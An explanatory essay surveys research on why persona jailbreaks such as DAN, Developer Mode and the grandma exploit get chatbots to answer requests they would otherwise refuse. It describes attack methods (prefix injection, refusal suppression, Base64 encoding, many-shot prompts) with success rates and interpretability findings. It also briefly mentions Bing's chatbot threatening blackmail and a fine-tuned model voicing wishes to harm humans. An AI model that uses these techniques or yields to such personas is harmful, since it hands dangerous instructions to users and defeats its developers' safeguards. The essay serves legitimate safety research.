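# Why persona jailbreaks work: competing objectives, simulators and the Waluigi effect

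## What a persona jailbreak is, and how a chatbot learns to refuse

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast quantity of text to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which companies train to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or writing malware. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user sends) that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. A persona jailbreak does this by giving the model a character to play or a fictional scene, so that the character answers what the chatbot would have refused.

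In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak using two prompts. The first, P, is a request for something the developers trained the model to avoid. The user sends a modified version, P′, and the attack succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is on topic for P. The reply need not be accurate, because the definition concerns only whether the model refuses.

In a persona jailbreak, P usually appears in P′ more or less word for word. Anyone who reads the prompt can see what the user wants, and the only change is who is supposed to answer. Many other jailbreaks disguise the request, for example by encoding it or splitting it into pieces, so it is easy to see why the model might fail to refuse. It is not obvious why adding a persona should work on a model that refuses the same request when it stands alone.

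### DAN, Developer Mode and the grandma exploit

The best-known persona jailbreaks date from the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", came out of online forums, and *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for help with crime, still includes it among its attacks. The user tells the model to play a character called DAN who ignores every moral limit on AI. The prompt is long, and Wei and colleagues describe dense instructions for playing the part, plus an instruction to begin DAN's answers with the character's name.

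In a Developer Mode jailbreak, the user tells ChatGPT to remain the assistant but behave as though its makers had switched on a special testing mode, though no such mode existed. Common versions ask for two answers to every question, the normal one and one from the supposed mode, so the same reply can contain both a polite refusal and the forbidden text.

The grandma exploit uses a gentler persona. In the version Deseret News described, users asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a dead grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about making napalm, and it gave them the instructions. Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI* mentions Linux malware presented in the same loving voice. An April 2023 entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'*, describes how users got Clyde, which ran on OpenAI's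 technology, to explain napalm, methamphetamine and malware.

DAN is a rebel, and the DAN prompt is largely about rules and breaking them. The grandmother is a kind old woman who knows some chemistry, and she breaks no rule inside her story. A theory that persona jailbreaks work by evoking a villain therefore explains DAN more easily than it explains the grandmother.

### From text prediction to refusal

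A model learns to refuse only after a good deal of other training. Wei and colleagues list the training objectives, in order, as language modelling, instruction following and safety.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes language modelling as predicting which tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) are likely to come next in a sequence, assuming the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. The model is a probability distribution over the next token given all the tokens before it, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the network to reduce its prediction errors. This produces a base model, which has no policy of refusing. If the prompt is a question about napalm, the base model continues the text as such texts tend to go on, which might mean an answer, a second question,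 or a moderator closing the thread.

In instruction training, developers train the model on many requests paired with good replies, so that it learns to answer requests in the same way. They can build a crude chatbot without this step. Shanahan and colleagues explain that they only need to put a base model into a program that alternates its text with the user's, and start the conversation with a short script that describes a helpful assistant. But a chatbot built that way is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text.

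Chatbots learn to refuse through safety training, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare answers and say which is better, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The chat model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When a prompt asks for something harmful, raters prefer a refusal, so the chat model becomes likely to refuse such prompts. Raters also favour helpful answers to harmless prompts, so safety training and training to follow instructions overlap in practice. Some developers use another language model for part of the rating.

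A refusal is a reply like any other, and training makes it probable on prompts that resemble those in the training set. Nobody writes a rule about napalm into the network, so how reliably the model refuses less similar prompts depends on how it generalises.

RLHF also includes a KL penalty (named after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure behind it), which discourages the model from changing too much. Before RLHF starts, developers set aside a frozen copy of the model. During training, they compare the probabilities that the new model and the frozen copy give to each token the new model writes. The penalty is zero where the two probabilities match and high where the new model writes something the copy would hardly ever have written, and it is subtracted from the new model's score. Averaged over many answers, the penalty measures how far the new model has drifted from the copy.

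Developers want this penalty because the reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement. Without it, training tends to find odd strings of text that score well but that nobody likes. The penalty also keeps the trained model near its starting point, and the more weight developers give it, the nearer the model stays. Training makes a refusal more likely only if the added reward outweighs the penalty for shifting the probabilities, and habits that the raters had no reason to reward or discourage stay roughly as earlier training left them.

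The finished chatbot still writes the way a base model does. The surrounding program feeds it the whole conversation so far as one text. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Shanahan and colleagues call this autoregressive sampling. The model's own words thus become part of the text it uses to predict the next token. A reply that opens with an apology will most likely continue with a refusal, while one that opens with a cheerful line from a grandmother will most likely continue in her voice.

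Many current models write out long reasoning before they reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's safety report on its new model, this helps models follow the company's policies and resist attempts to bypass them. Models generate the reasoning one token at a time, just as they do the reply, and the reply depends on that reasoning.

### Directions inside a model

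Some of the evidence about jailbreaks comes from inside models, and much of it relies on one technique that uses internal directions. While a model processes a text, each layer of its network holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. That list is the model's internal state at that layer and token, and it gives a position in a space with one dimension per number. An internal direction is a direction in this space that tracks some property, such as whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse, or which persona it is playing.

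To find a direction for harmfulness, a researcher runs the model on a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, and records the internal state at the same layer and the same place in the text each time. The researcher then averages the states in each batch and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. How far a new state lies along the resulting direction is used as a measure of harmfulness. This measure can mislead, because subtraction picks up whatever differs between the batches. If the harmful requests are also longer or ruder, the direction will partly reflect length or rudeness.

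A reading of this kind shows only a correlation, so to test for cause, the researcher changes the model's internal states while it is writing. If a refusal direction causes refusal, adding it to those states should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it (cancelling the part of each state that lies along it) should make the model answer harmful ones. This technique is relevant to persona jailbreaks because two different failures look the same in the model's output. Once the model is playing a character, it may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful but answer anyway.

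### How well persona jailbreaks work now

The old fixed prompts have largely stopped working on the strongest models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful. One group of attacks put each request into each of six fixed templates, including DAN-style role play, which made 46,956 attempts per model. These attacks succeeded 80 times against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Claude Fable 5.

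Role play works better when the attacker writes a new prompt for each request. Franco's persuasion attack uses another language model to reword the request once, with devices such as an appeal to authority, a hypothetical or a role. Tree search takes more computation because it tries many rewordings and builds on those that come closest to working.

| Share of attempts that succeeded (Franco) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
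|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including DAN-style role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | no test |
| One persuasive rewording, including role play | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

None of these rows isolates role play. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the jump from Fable 5. Franco doubts that this explains all of it, because a better attacker should have raised the tree search results by about as much, and the gap there is far smaller. In a manual reading of some successes against Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies opened in refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied the substance anyway, so the first words of a reply influence the rest but don't determine it.

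Anthropic's own testers have found the same weakness. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that failures in several domains clustered in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model under two sets of safeguards, describes it as somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, the model was slightly more likely to voice an extremist persona when testers presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic adds that such lapses were not pervasive and that the standing instructions on its own chat site partly correct them.

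OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no separate figure for persona jailbreaks. The Astra system card credits new training for robustness. It also describes fixed tests in which half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused most of these attacks too. Comparisons with older models on the fixed tests somewhat favor Astra, because the attackers built the prompts to beat the older models.

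The best recent measurement for models whose weights anyone can download is rougher. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on 264 harmful requests, first stated plainly and then placed inside various attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective, with 35.7% of replies unsafe, while the share for attacks that encode the request or slightly change its wording was between 12.0% and 14.9%.

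That 35.7% is hard to trust because the benchmark's automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies in a check against human labels. If the judge had erred that often in the main run, it would have reported a rate above 35.7% even if every reply had been safe, so its error rate there must have been lower, by an unknown amount. The ranking of attacks is probably more reliable than the rate itself, although the judge may err more often on fiction than on plain text. Across all attacks combined, three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies than they did to the plain requests.

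A role does not always make a model easier to jailbreak. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the model had no role. Fifteen role prompts shared by users changed that rate by amounts ranging from a 10-point drop to a 50-point rise, and the same persona could affect different models very differently. Any theory that playing a role switches safety off, whatever the role, must account for these results.

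### Four explanations

The main explanations come from four texts. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, asks what sort of thing a model becomes when it is trained only to predict text. In *The Waluigi Effect* (2023), Cleo Nardo asks why training a chatbot towards one character might make the opposite character easier to call up. Shanahan and colleagues (May 2023) propose describing what chatbots do as role play, to avoid treating them as people. Wei and colleagues (2023) ask why safety training works on some prompts and fails on others. They trace the failures to conflicts between a model's training objectives, and to abilities that safety training did not cover.

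## Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

An attacker exploits what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives by writing a prompt that forces the model either to give the forbidden answer or to produce a reply that its training in text prediction and instruction following made very unlikely. Mismatched generalization arises because a model learns to predict text from a far larger and more varied dataset than the set of prompts it learns to refuse, so it can handle many prompts that safety training never covered.

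### How DAN makes refusal unlikely

Wei and colleagues illustrate competing objectives with two attacks simpler than any persona jailbreak. In prefix injection, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a phrase of eager agreement and then answer the request. Safety training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, and the instruction about the opening phrase looks harmless, so the model writes it. Ordinary text rarely moves from eager agreement to refusal, so the most likely continuation is an answer. In refusal suppression, the user forbids apologies, disclaimers and words that refusals usually contain. This makes the usual openings of a refusal unlikely, and once a reply has begun another way, the model tends to continue without refusing.

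To check that the wording mattered, Wei and colleagues changed one thing in each attack and ran it again. On GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, prefix injection succeeded on 7 of 32 harmful prompts (22%), but on only 2 (6%) when the required opening was "Hello!". Refusal suppression succeeded on 8 (25%), and on none when the rules encouraged apologies and disclaimers. These counts are too small for the exact rates to mean much. But the altered prompts were nearly as odd as the originals, so they should have worked about as well if oddness alone defeated safety training.

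The DAN prompt makes refusal less likely through both instruction following and text prediction. A reply in the chatbot's usual voice would break many of the prompt's instructions at once. The prompt also requires the reply to open with the name of a character who supposedly answers everything, and a polite refusal is an unlikely continuation of that opening.

### The conflict in numbers

The KL penalty gives this conflict a precise form. For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the reply probabilities p that maximise

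average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

where p₀ is the starting model and β is the weight on the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it for each prompt separately:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here y is a reply, r is its reward, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Because Z(x) is the same for every reply, it cancels when we compare two kinds of reply. If all refusals earn one reward and all harmful answers a lower one, then

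trained odds of refusal = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward gap multiplies the odds of refusal by 100. If the starting model is as likely to refuse a plain request as to answer it, training raises the odds from 1:1 to 100:1, and the trained model refuses 99% of the time. If a persona prompt lowers the starting odds for the same request to 1:1,000, the same reward gap raises them only to 1:10, and the model answers about ten times in eleven. To reach 100:1 under the persona, training would have to multiply the odds by 100,000, which takes a reward gap two and a half times as large.

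The developers could also lower β. Halving it squares the multiplier, from 100 to 10,000, and the odds under the persona become 10:1 in favour of refusal. But every flaw in the reward model also has more influence, and an attacker can look for another persona with even lower starting odds of refusal.

Real training only approximates the formula. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance from its starting point. The example depends only on the model staying near that point, which it does either way.

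More seriously, the formula assumes that training finds the best solution for every prompt, but developers train on only some prompts and hope its effects carry over to the rest. Mismatched generalization occurs when they don't. If safety training has no effect on some type of prompt, the multiplier there is 1, and odds of 1:1,000 stay at 1:1,000. With competing objectives, training does change the odds, but the multiplier is too small.

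Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalization is Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned Base64 from its training text well enough to follow encoded instructions, but its safety training probably contained no such prompts. The attack succeeded on 34% of the curated prompts when both the request and the reply were in Base64, compared with 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the reply was.

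### The 2023 tests

Wei and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2023, on models that are now long out of date. They tried 30 methods on the 32 curated prompts, which were taken or adapted from the developers' own safety testing. They then ran the three best attacks on 317 more prompts, written by GPT-4, that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak. They labelled the replies by hand.

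Four of the methods were popular role-play prompts from a website for sharing jailbreaks. AIM is a persona instructed to be immoral and to begin its answers with its name. Evil Confidant is similar. The other two are versions of Developer Mode, one of which has the model rant about the request before answering it.

| Success on the 32 curated prompts (Wei and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
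|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |

On the 317 further prompts, AIM succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4 and never against Claude.

Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, but their own results include a 9% success rate (three of 32 prompts). They point to evidence that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role play. They also report that, under these personas, Claude refused a harmless control question, a riddle whose answer is "unicorn". In their appendix, however, Claude failed the control under AIM and Evil Confidant but answered it correctly under both versions of Developer Mode.

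So Claude may have learned to refuse the AIM and Evil Confidant personas, whatever the user asked. Under plain Developer Mode it answered the riddle and refused all 32 harmful prompts, which looks more like telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though one riddle per persona is weak evidence. Wei and colleagues conclude that targeted training is insufficient, because Claude remained vulnerable to other attacks. One that combined Base64 with a forced opening and style rules succeeded on 84% of the prompts, and at least one attack worked on each of the 32. Their conclusion is fair for jailbreaks in general. But the Claude results suggest that targeted training can be very effective against persona jailbreaks, while also making the model refuse some harmless role play.

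Wei and colleagues also argue that scaling up alone will fix neither failure. Their evidence on mismatched generalization is good. The Base64 attack succeeded on 3% of prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand it, and on 34% with the more capable GPT-4. The success rate of their strongest combined attack rose from 3% to 94%. When a model can read more codes, its safety training has to cover more of them.

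The argument about competing objectives is mostly theoretical. The training objective behind GPT-4 contains a KL penalty and a term for predicting ordinary text, so a trade-off between safety and prediction exists at any model size, and Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may need to build in human values from the start of training. But all four role-play attacks did worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had also given GPT-4 much more safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Franco's near-zero rates for fixed templates on recent Claude models don't isolate it either, because developers changed far more than size in between. The newer results do make it doubtful that the trade-off must leave a model badly exposed to any particular persona.

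Wei and colleagues conclude from the Base64 result that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode Base64 won't catch a request written in it. The principle applies less obviously to persona jailbreaks, where the request is usually written in plain language and a much weaker model could spot it.

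### Where a persona prompt belongs

Wei and colleagues attribute role play jailbreaks to competing objectives, but persona prompts also fit mismatched generalization. DAN's instructions and forced opening compete with refusal, and DAN is also a long, strange text unlike most of what safety training contains. Claude resisted such prompts after training on role play, as one would expect if its earlier safety training had not covered them. The Evil Confidant results are also ambiguous. The persona never worked on GPT-4 as a user's message, but it succeeded on 53% of prompts when Wei and colleagues moved it to the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions. Perhaps GPT-4 follows instructions there more readily, or perhaps OpenAI had trained it against this popular prompt only in user messages.

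*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) later separated the two categories differently. It classifies DAN under competing objectives but forced openings under mismatched generalization, at least where the attacker can write the first words of the reply directly. A DAN user only asks the model for a particular opening, but the effect on the rest of the reply is much the same.

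Measuring a model's internal representations is one way to distinguish the two explanations. If safety training loses to a competing objective, the model should still represent the request as harmful. If safety training doesn't generalize to the prompt, that representation may be missing too. This test only works if models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

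Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's request with its states a few tokens later, at the end of the markers that close the user's turn. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its state at the end of the request was closer to those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the markers it was closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. In Meta's Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

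To test for causation, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

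DAN appears to be one of these. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, before it began to reply. Successful DAN prompts left harmfulness high and refusal low, while an attack that hides the request in computer code lowered both. This is roughly the difference one would expect between competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Both signals became strong once the model began answering a DAN prompt, but by then it was too late to change the course of the reply.

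An earlier study points the other way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that effective jailbreaks, including personas, noticeably lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the four models they examined. They also computed the average internal change that each type of jailbreak produced, and subtracted it while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. Subtracting the change for AIM left at most about 4% of these still working on average, whereas subtracting a random change of the same size left 57% to 71%. The subtraction worked on attacks that Wei and colleagues attribute to different failures.

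That looks like a single mechanism, but it could also happen with several, because every successful jailbreak ends without a refusal and a correction at that last step could work whatever the earlier cause. Ball and colleagues also measured harmfulness mainly at the marker that ends the instruction, where the signal may largely reflect refusal. Partly for this reason, they also tried averaging the measurement over the whole prompt.

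### The safety relay

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the most detailed test on personas in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a benign one that had the same topic, grammatical form and requested format, so that the difference between a model's internal states on the two would reflect little besides harm. They then placed both versions inside four role-play templates. Across four open models and two sets of requests, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but only between 0% and 10.4% under role play. The refusal rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B fell from 99.4% to zero on one set.

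Each template has a persona before the request, a scenario around it, and a suffix after it that sets out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The researchers tested all eight combinations. These are averages for three of the models:

| Parts of the role play present (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
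| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

A persona alone adds only 3.7 points (before rounding), while a scenario and suffix without a persona produce most of the increase seen with all three. The persona's effect is also the least certain. The judge models marked about 16% of replies in this test, including those from the fourth model, as uncertain. If all the uncertain labels were wrong in the least favourable way, adding a persona to the other two parts might not increase harmful answers, but the large effects of combining a scenario and suffix would remain.

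Chowdhury and colleagues took the difference between the models' average internal states on harmful and benign requests, first without role play and then with it. They measured how much of the original difference remained along its original direction, with 1 meaning full strength and 0 meaning none. They call this score harmfulness retention when measured at the request, and refusal transfer when measured at the tokens that introduce the reply, just before the model writes its first word.

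When role play overturned a refusal, harmfulness retention in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 on one set of requests, while refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the models still refused despite the role play, harmfulness retention was about the same, but refusal transfer was 0.26 to 0.30. The researchers call the proposed link from harmfulness to refusal the "safety relay". They call the pattern of a strong signal at the request and a weak one at the reply "safety-relay attenuation".

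They then repaired the signal by adding the missing difference back at the start of the reply, without changing the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best settings restored refusal in all of the overturned cases under all four templates. Results were less consistent elsewhere. For Qwen3-14B, the repair raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points under one template and 0.2 under another. These results show that the states at the start of the reply can control refusal. However, the researchers built and tested each repair on the same requests, so the figures probably overstate how well it would work on new ones.

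On balance this favours competing objectives. The models still separate harmful requests from benign ones, and much of the effect comes from text that sets a task and dictates the form of the answer, as in Wei and colleagues' reading of DAN. But the models process text from left to right, so a suffix placed after the request can't alter the internal states at the request itself, and some of the harmfulness signal would survive there whatever the reason for the jailbreak. This makes the high score at the request weaker evidence for competing objectives, though it can't explain why refusal transfer was higher when the model refused, since the templates were the same.

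One form of mismatched generalization also fits the measurements. Safety training may have taught the model to turn a harmfulness signal into a refusal only in prompts that resemble ordinary requests. In a role play, the signal would then be present but would not trigger a refusal, even without a conflict between objectives. Low refusal transfer therefore doesn't distinguish mismatched generalization from competing objectives.

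A successful defence also doesn't show whether competing objectives or mismatched generalization is the cause. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions rise together, and used a KL penalty to limit drift from the starting model only on harmless prompts. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B. The training strengthens the link from harmfulness to refusal, which would help if that link had failed to generalise. It also leaves the model free to move away from its starting behaviour on harmful prompts, which would help if that earlier behaviour had been overriding refusal.

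## The language model as a simulator of characters

In Wei and colleagues' account, DAN makes refusal unlikely, and strict enough formatting rules might do the same. janus's essay leads to an explanation in which the character itself matters. The essay appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and describes base models such as GPT-3.

### Simulator and simulacra

janus argues that a base model only continues text, so it is neither an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, nor an oracle, which tries to give true answers. Earlier writers on advanced AI often imagined one or the other. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells one of janus's examples, in which a user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The second prompt gave the model a different text to continue, one in which a very clever machine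 was about to speak.

janus calls the model a simulator and the things it produces in text simulacra, and compares the two to the laws of physics and the objects that obey them. If a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't learned the material, since another student passes under the same laws. In the same way, one prompt may produce a liar and the next an honest doctor. The characters have beliefs and aims, while the rule that continues the text has none.

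The analogy is imperfect, as janus acknowledges, because a simulacrum draws on knowledge stored in the network, which other characters can use too, while a student's knowledge is in the student's own head. This matters for jailbreaks because, if the network has learned how to make napalm, the grandmother can draw on the same knowledge of chemistry as the assistant who refuses to discuss it, and they differ only in what they are willing to say.

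janus also proposes a prediction orthogonality thesis: a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. It follows from an older thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, plus the assumption that agents are predictable in principle. Better prediction therefore doesn't make the characters any kinder. It doesn't make them all cleverer either, because a model that predicts chess beginners well will reproduce their mistakes.

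The argument relies on the fact that base training scores each prediction against existing text. The model's predictions during training don't affect what it sees next, so training doesn't reward it for choosing words for their consequences. For this reason janus rejects the idea that the model is an agent that wants to play roles. One would expect such an agent to make its text easier to predict or to resist being switched off, but janus sees no evidence of this.

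### The prompt as evidence

If janus is right, the assistant is one character among many, and the model has only the text to indicate who is speaking. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a character c after a text t:

P(c | t) = P(t | c) × P(c) / P(t)

Here P(c) is the probability of the character before the text, and P(t | c) is how likely the text would be if that character were speaking. The network need not carry out this calculation explicitly. But a good predictor has to act roughly as if it did, because the probability of the next token is an average over the possible speakers, weighted by how probable each one is:

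P(next token | t) = sum over c of P(next token | t, c) × P(c | t)

When we compare two characters, P(t) cancels:

new odds = old odds × P(t | villain) / P(t | assistant)

Suppose the odds that a villain is speaking start at 1:1,000, and each line of the prompt is ten times more likely if the villain is speaking than if the assistant is.

| Lines of prompt | Odds of villain to assistant | Probability of villain |
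|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1:100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1:10 | 9% |
| 3 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 4 | 10:1 | 91% |

If the villain always answers a harmful request and the assistant never does, the last column also gives the chance of a harmful answer. Each line is equally strong evidence, yet the first two barely change that chance and the next two make a harmful answer nearly certain. This may be one reason DAN prompts are so long. It also explains why a persona prompt can lower the starting odds of refusal, which the earlier KL example assumed.

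Any character who would answer could replace the villain in this example. A prompt about a grandmother and her bedtime stories makes a speaker with no reason to refuse more likely, so the simulator account applies to the grandma exploit as well as to DAN. Nardo's Waluigi effect is a narrower claim because it concerns only the assistant's opposite.

Real prompts complicate the example in two ways. First, ten paraphrases of one line don't provide ten times the evidence, because once the first has appeared, the others are likely whichever character is speaking. Second, the user writes the prompt, so an instruction to play a villain is evidence for a villain only if such instructions usually precede a villain's speech. If safety training has included many examples of an assistant declining the part, the same instruction may instead be evidence for the assistant, which would fit Claude v1.3's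 resistance to AIM.

The safety-relay study doesn't fit a simple version of this account well, because the scenario and the task instructions had a larger effect than the persona. Those parts may also be evidence about who is speaking, but if so, almost any text could be, and the account predicts less.

### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan and colleagues apply janus's idea to chatbots. A short script casts a simple chatbot as a helpful assistant, but the conversation keeps growing, so what the user and the chatbot say can extend the role or overwrite it. The user may do this unintentionally. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened blackmail and declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues point out that fiction is full of rejected lovers and of AI systems that turn on people, so a model has many examples of both roles to draw on.

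Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who knows the part before the play begins. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which the user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without settling on an object, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects.

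To test whether a chatbot playing twenty questions chose an object at the start, a player can give up, ask for the object, and then have the chatbot generate that reply again. Sometimes it names a different object that fits all its earlier answers, which it could not do if it had already chosen one. Shanahan and colleagues argue that characters work the same way. The chatbot maintains a superposition of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over the characters still consistent with the conversation, and each new line narrows it.

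The test shows that the model had not committed to an object. It doesn't show that the network contains a list of objects or characters, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on that. They also note that a chatbot could commit by writing its choice in a hidden monologue, and current models could do so in their reasoning. Regenerating a jailbroken reply would also reveal little about why the jailbreak worked, because we would expect a mixture of refusals and harmful answers both from a superposition of characters and from competing objectives that leave the odds of refusal near even.

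Shanahan and colleagues argue that a successful jailbreak shows that the base model can produce unpleasant characters, but does not reveal an entity with its own agenda. In the May 2023 preprint of their November 2023 Nature paper, they write that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down." On this view, DAN is no more the model's true self than the polite assistant is, although people sometimes take a jailbreak as a glimpse of what the model is really like. Jailbreaks are still a safety problem, because dangerous instructions work equally well whichever character gives them, and a chatbot that can send email or spend money can do real harm while playing a part.

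### Is a trained chatbot still a simulator?

Both texts are mainly about base models, but the chatbots people jailbreak have been trained much further. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how this training affects their metaphor, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. They still find it useful to describe trained chatbots as playing roles, partly because some forms of RLHF make chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, which should not be taken literally.

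The objection is serious because RLHF removes the feature of base training that janus relied on. A model rewarded for its own replies can learn to choose words for their effect on the score. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes current chatbots as "a different beast" from base models. Base models fluctuate between voices and personalities, while a chatbot trained to be helpful, harmless and honest shows some robustness and purpose.

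A defender of the simulator view can reply that this steadiness is a trained performance. According to Astral Codex Ten, rewarding good characters and punishing bad ones leaves a simulator that only ever plays the helpful assistant. That claim is too strong, because persona jailbreaks can still get the model to play other characters.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a version that allows for jailbreaks. They propose that a model first learns a distribution over personas from its training text. Each later training example is evidence about the assistant, favouring personas that would give the rewarded reply. The result is still a distribution, and the prompt can shift it again. This explains many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples give overwhelming evidence that this assistant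 complies with everything, whereas DAN replaces the assistant.

The best evidence Marks and colleagues cite concerns how training generalises. A model trained to write insecure code in response to simple coding tasks also began to express a wish to harm humans. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious, although the code was the same. Marks and colleagues explain this by proposing that training changes how the model represents the assistant, since someone who inserts flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions. If the model were merely learning a habit of writing bad code, the prompts should have made little difference.

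Other observations by Marks and colleagues fit this view less well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss, in which heads meant a maths problem the model tends to prefer and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences therefore seem to have influenced the model even when it was writing the user's turn.

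Similarly, when they gave the model the start of a document about making anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. A pure simulator would have continued the document. Some refusals therefore seem to depend on the content, regardless of who is supposed to be speaking, so changing the character should do less to get around them. This may partly explain why fixed persona templates now fail so often against recent Claude models.

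Yet much of the base model survives later training. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a data file. Marks and colleagues doubt that such observations show how complete their account is. They expect that much more later training could make the account less accurate, though they noticed no decline in 2025.

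Marks and colleagues' account is also hard to refute. Some jailbreaks use meaningless text, found by automated search, that no plausible character would take as a reason to comply. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is still simulating the assistant in these cases, but badly. That may be true, but almost any behaviour that doesn't fit the account could be explained the same way.

### The Assistant Axis

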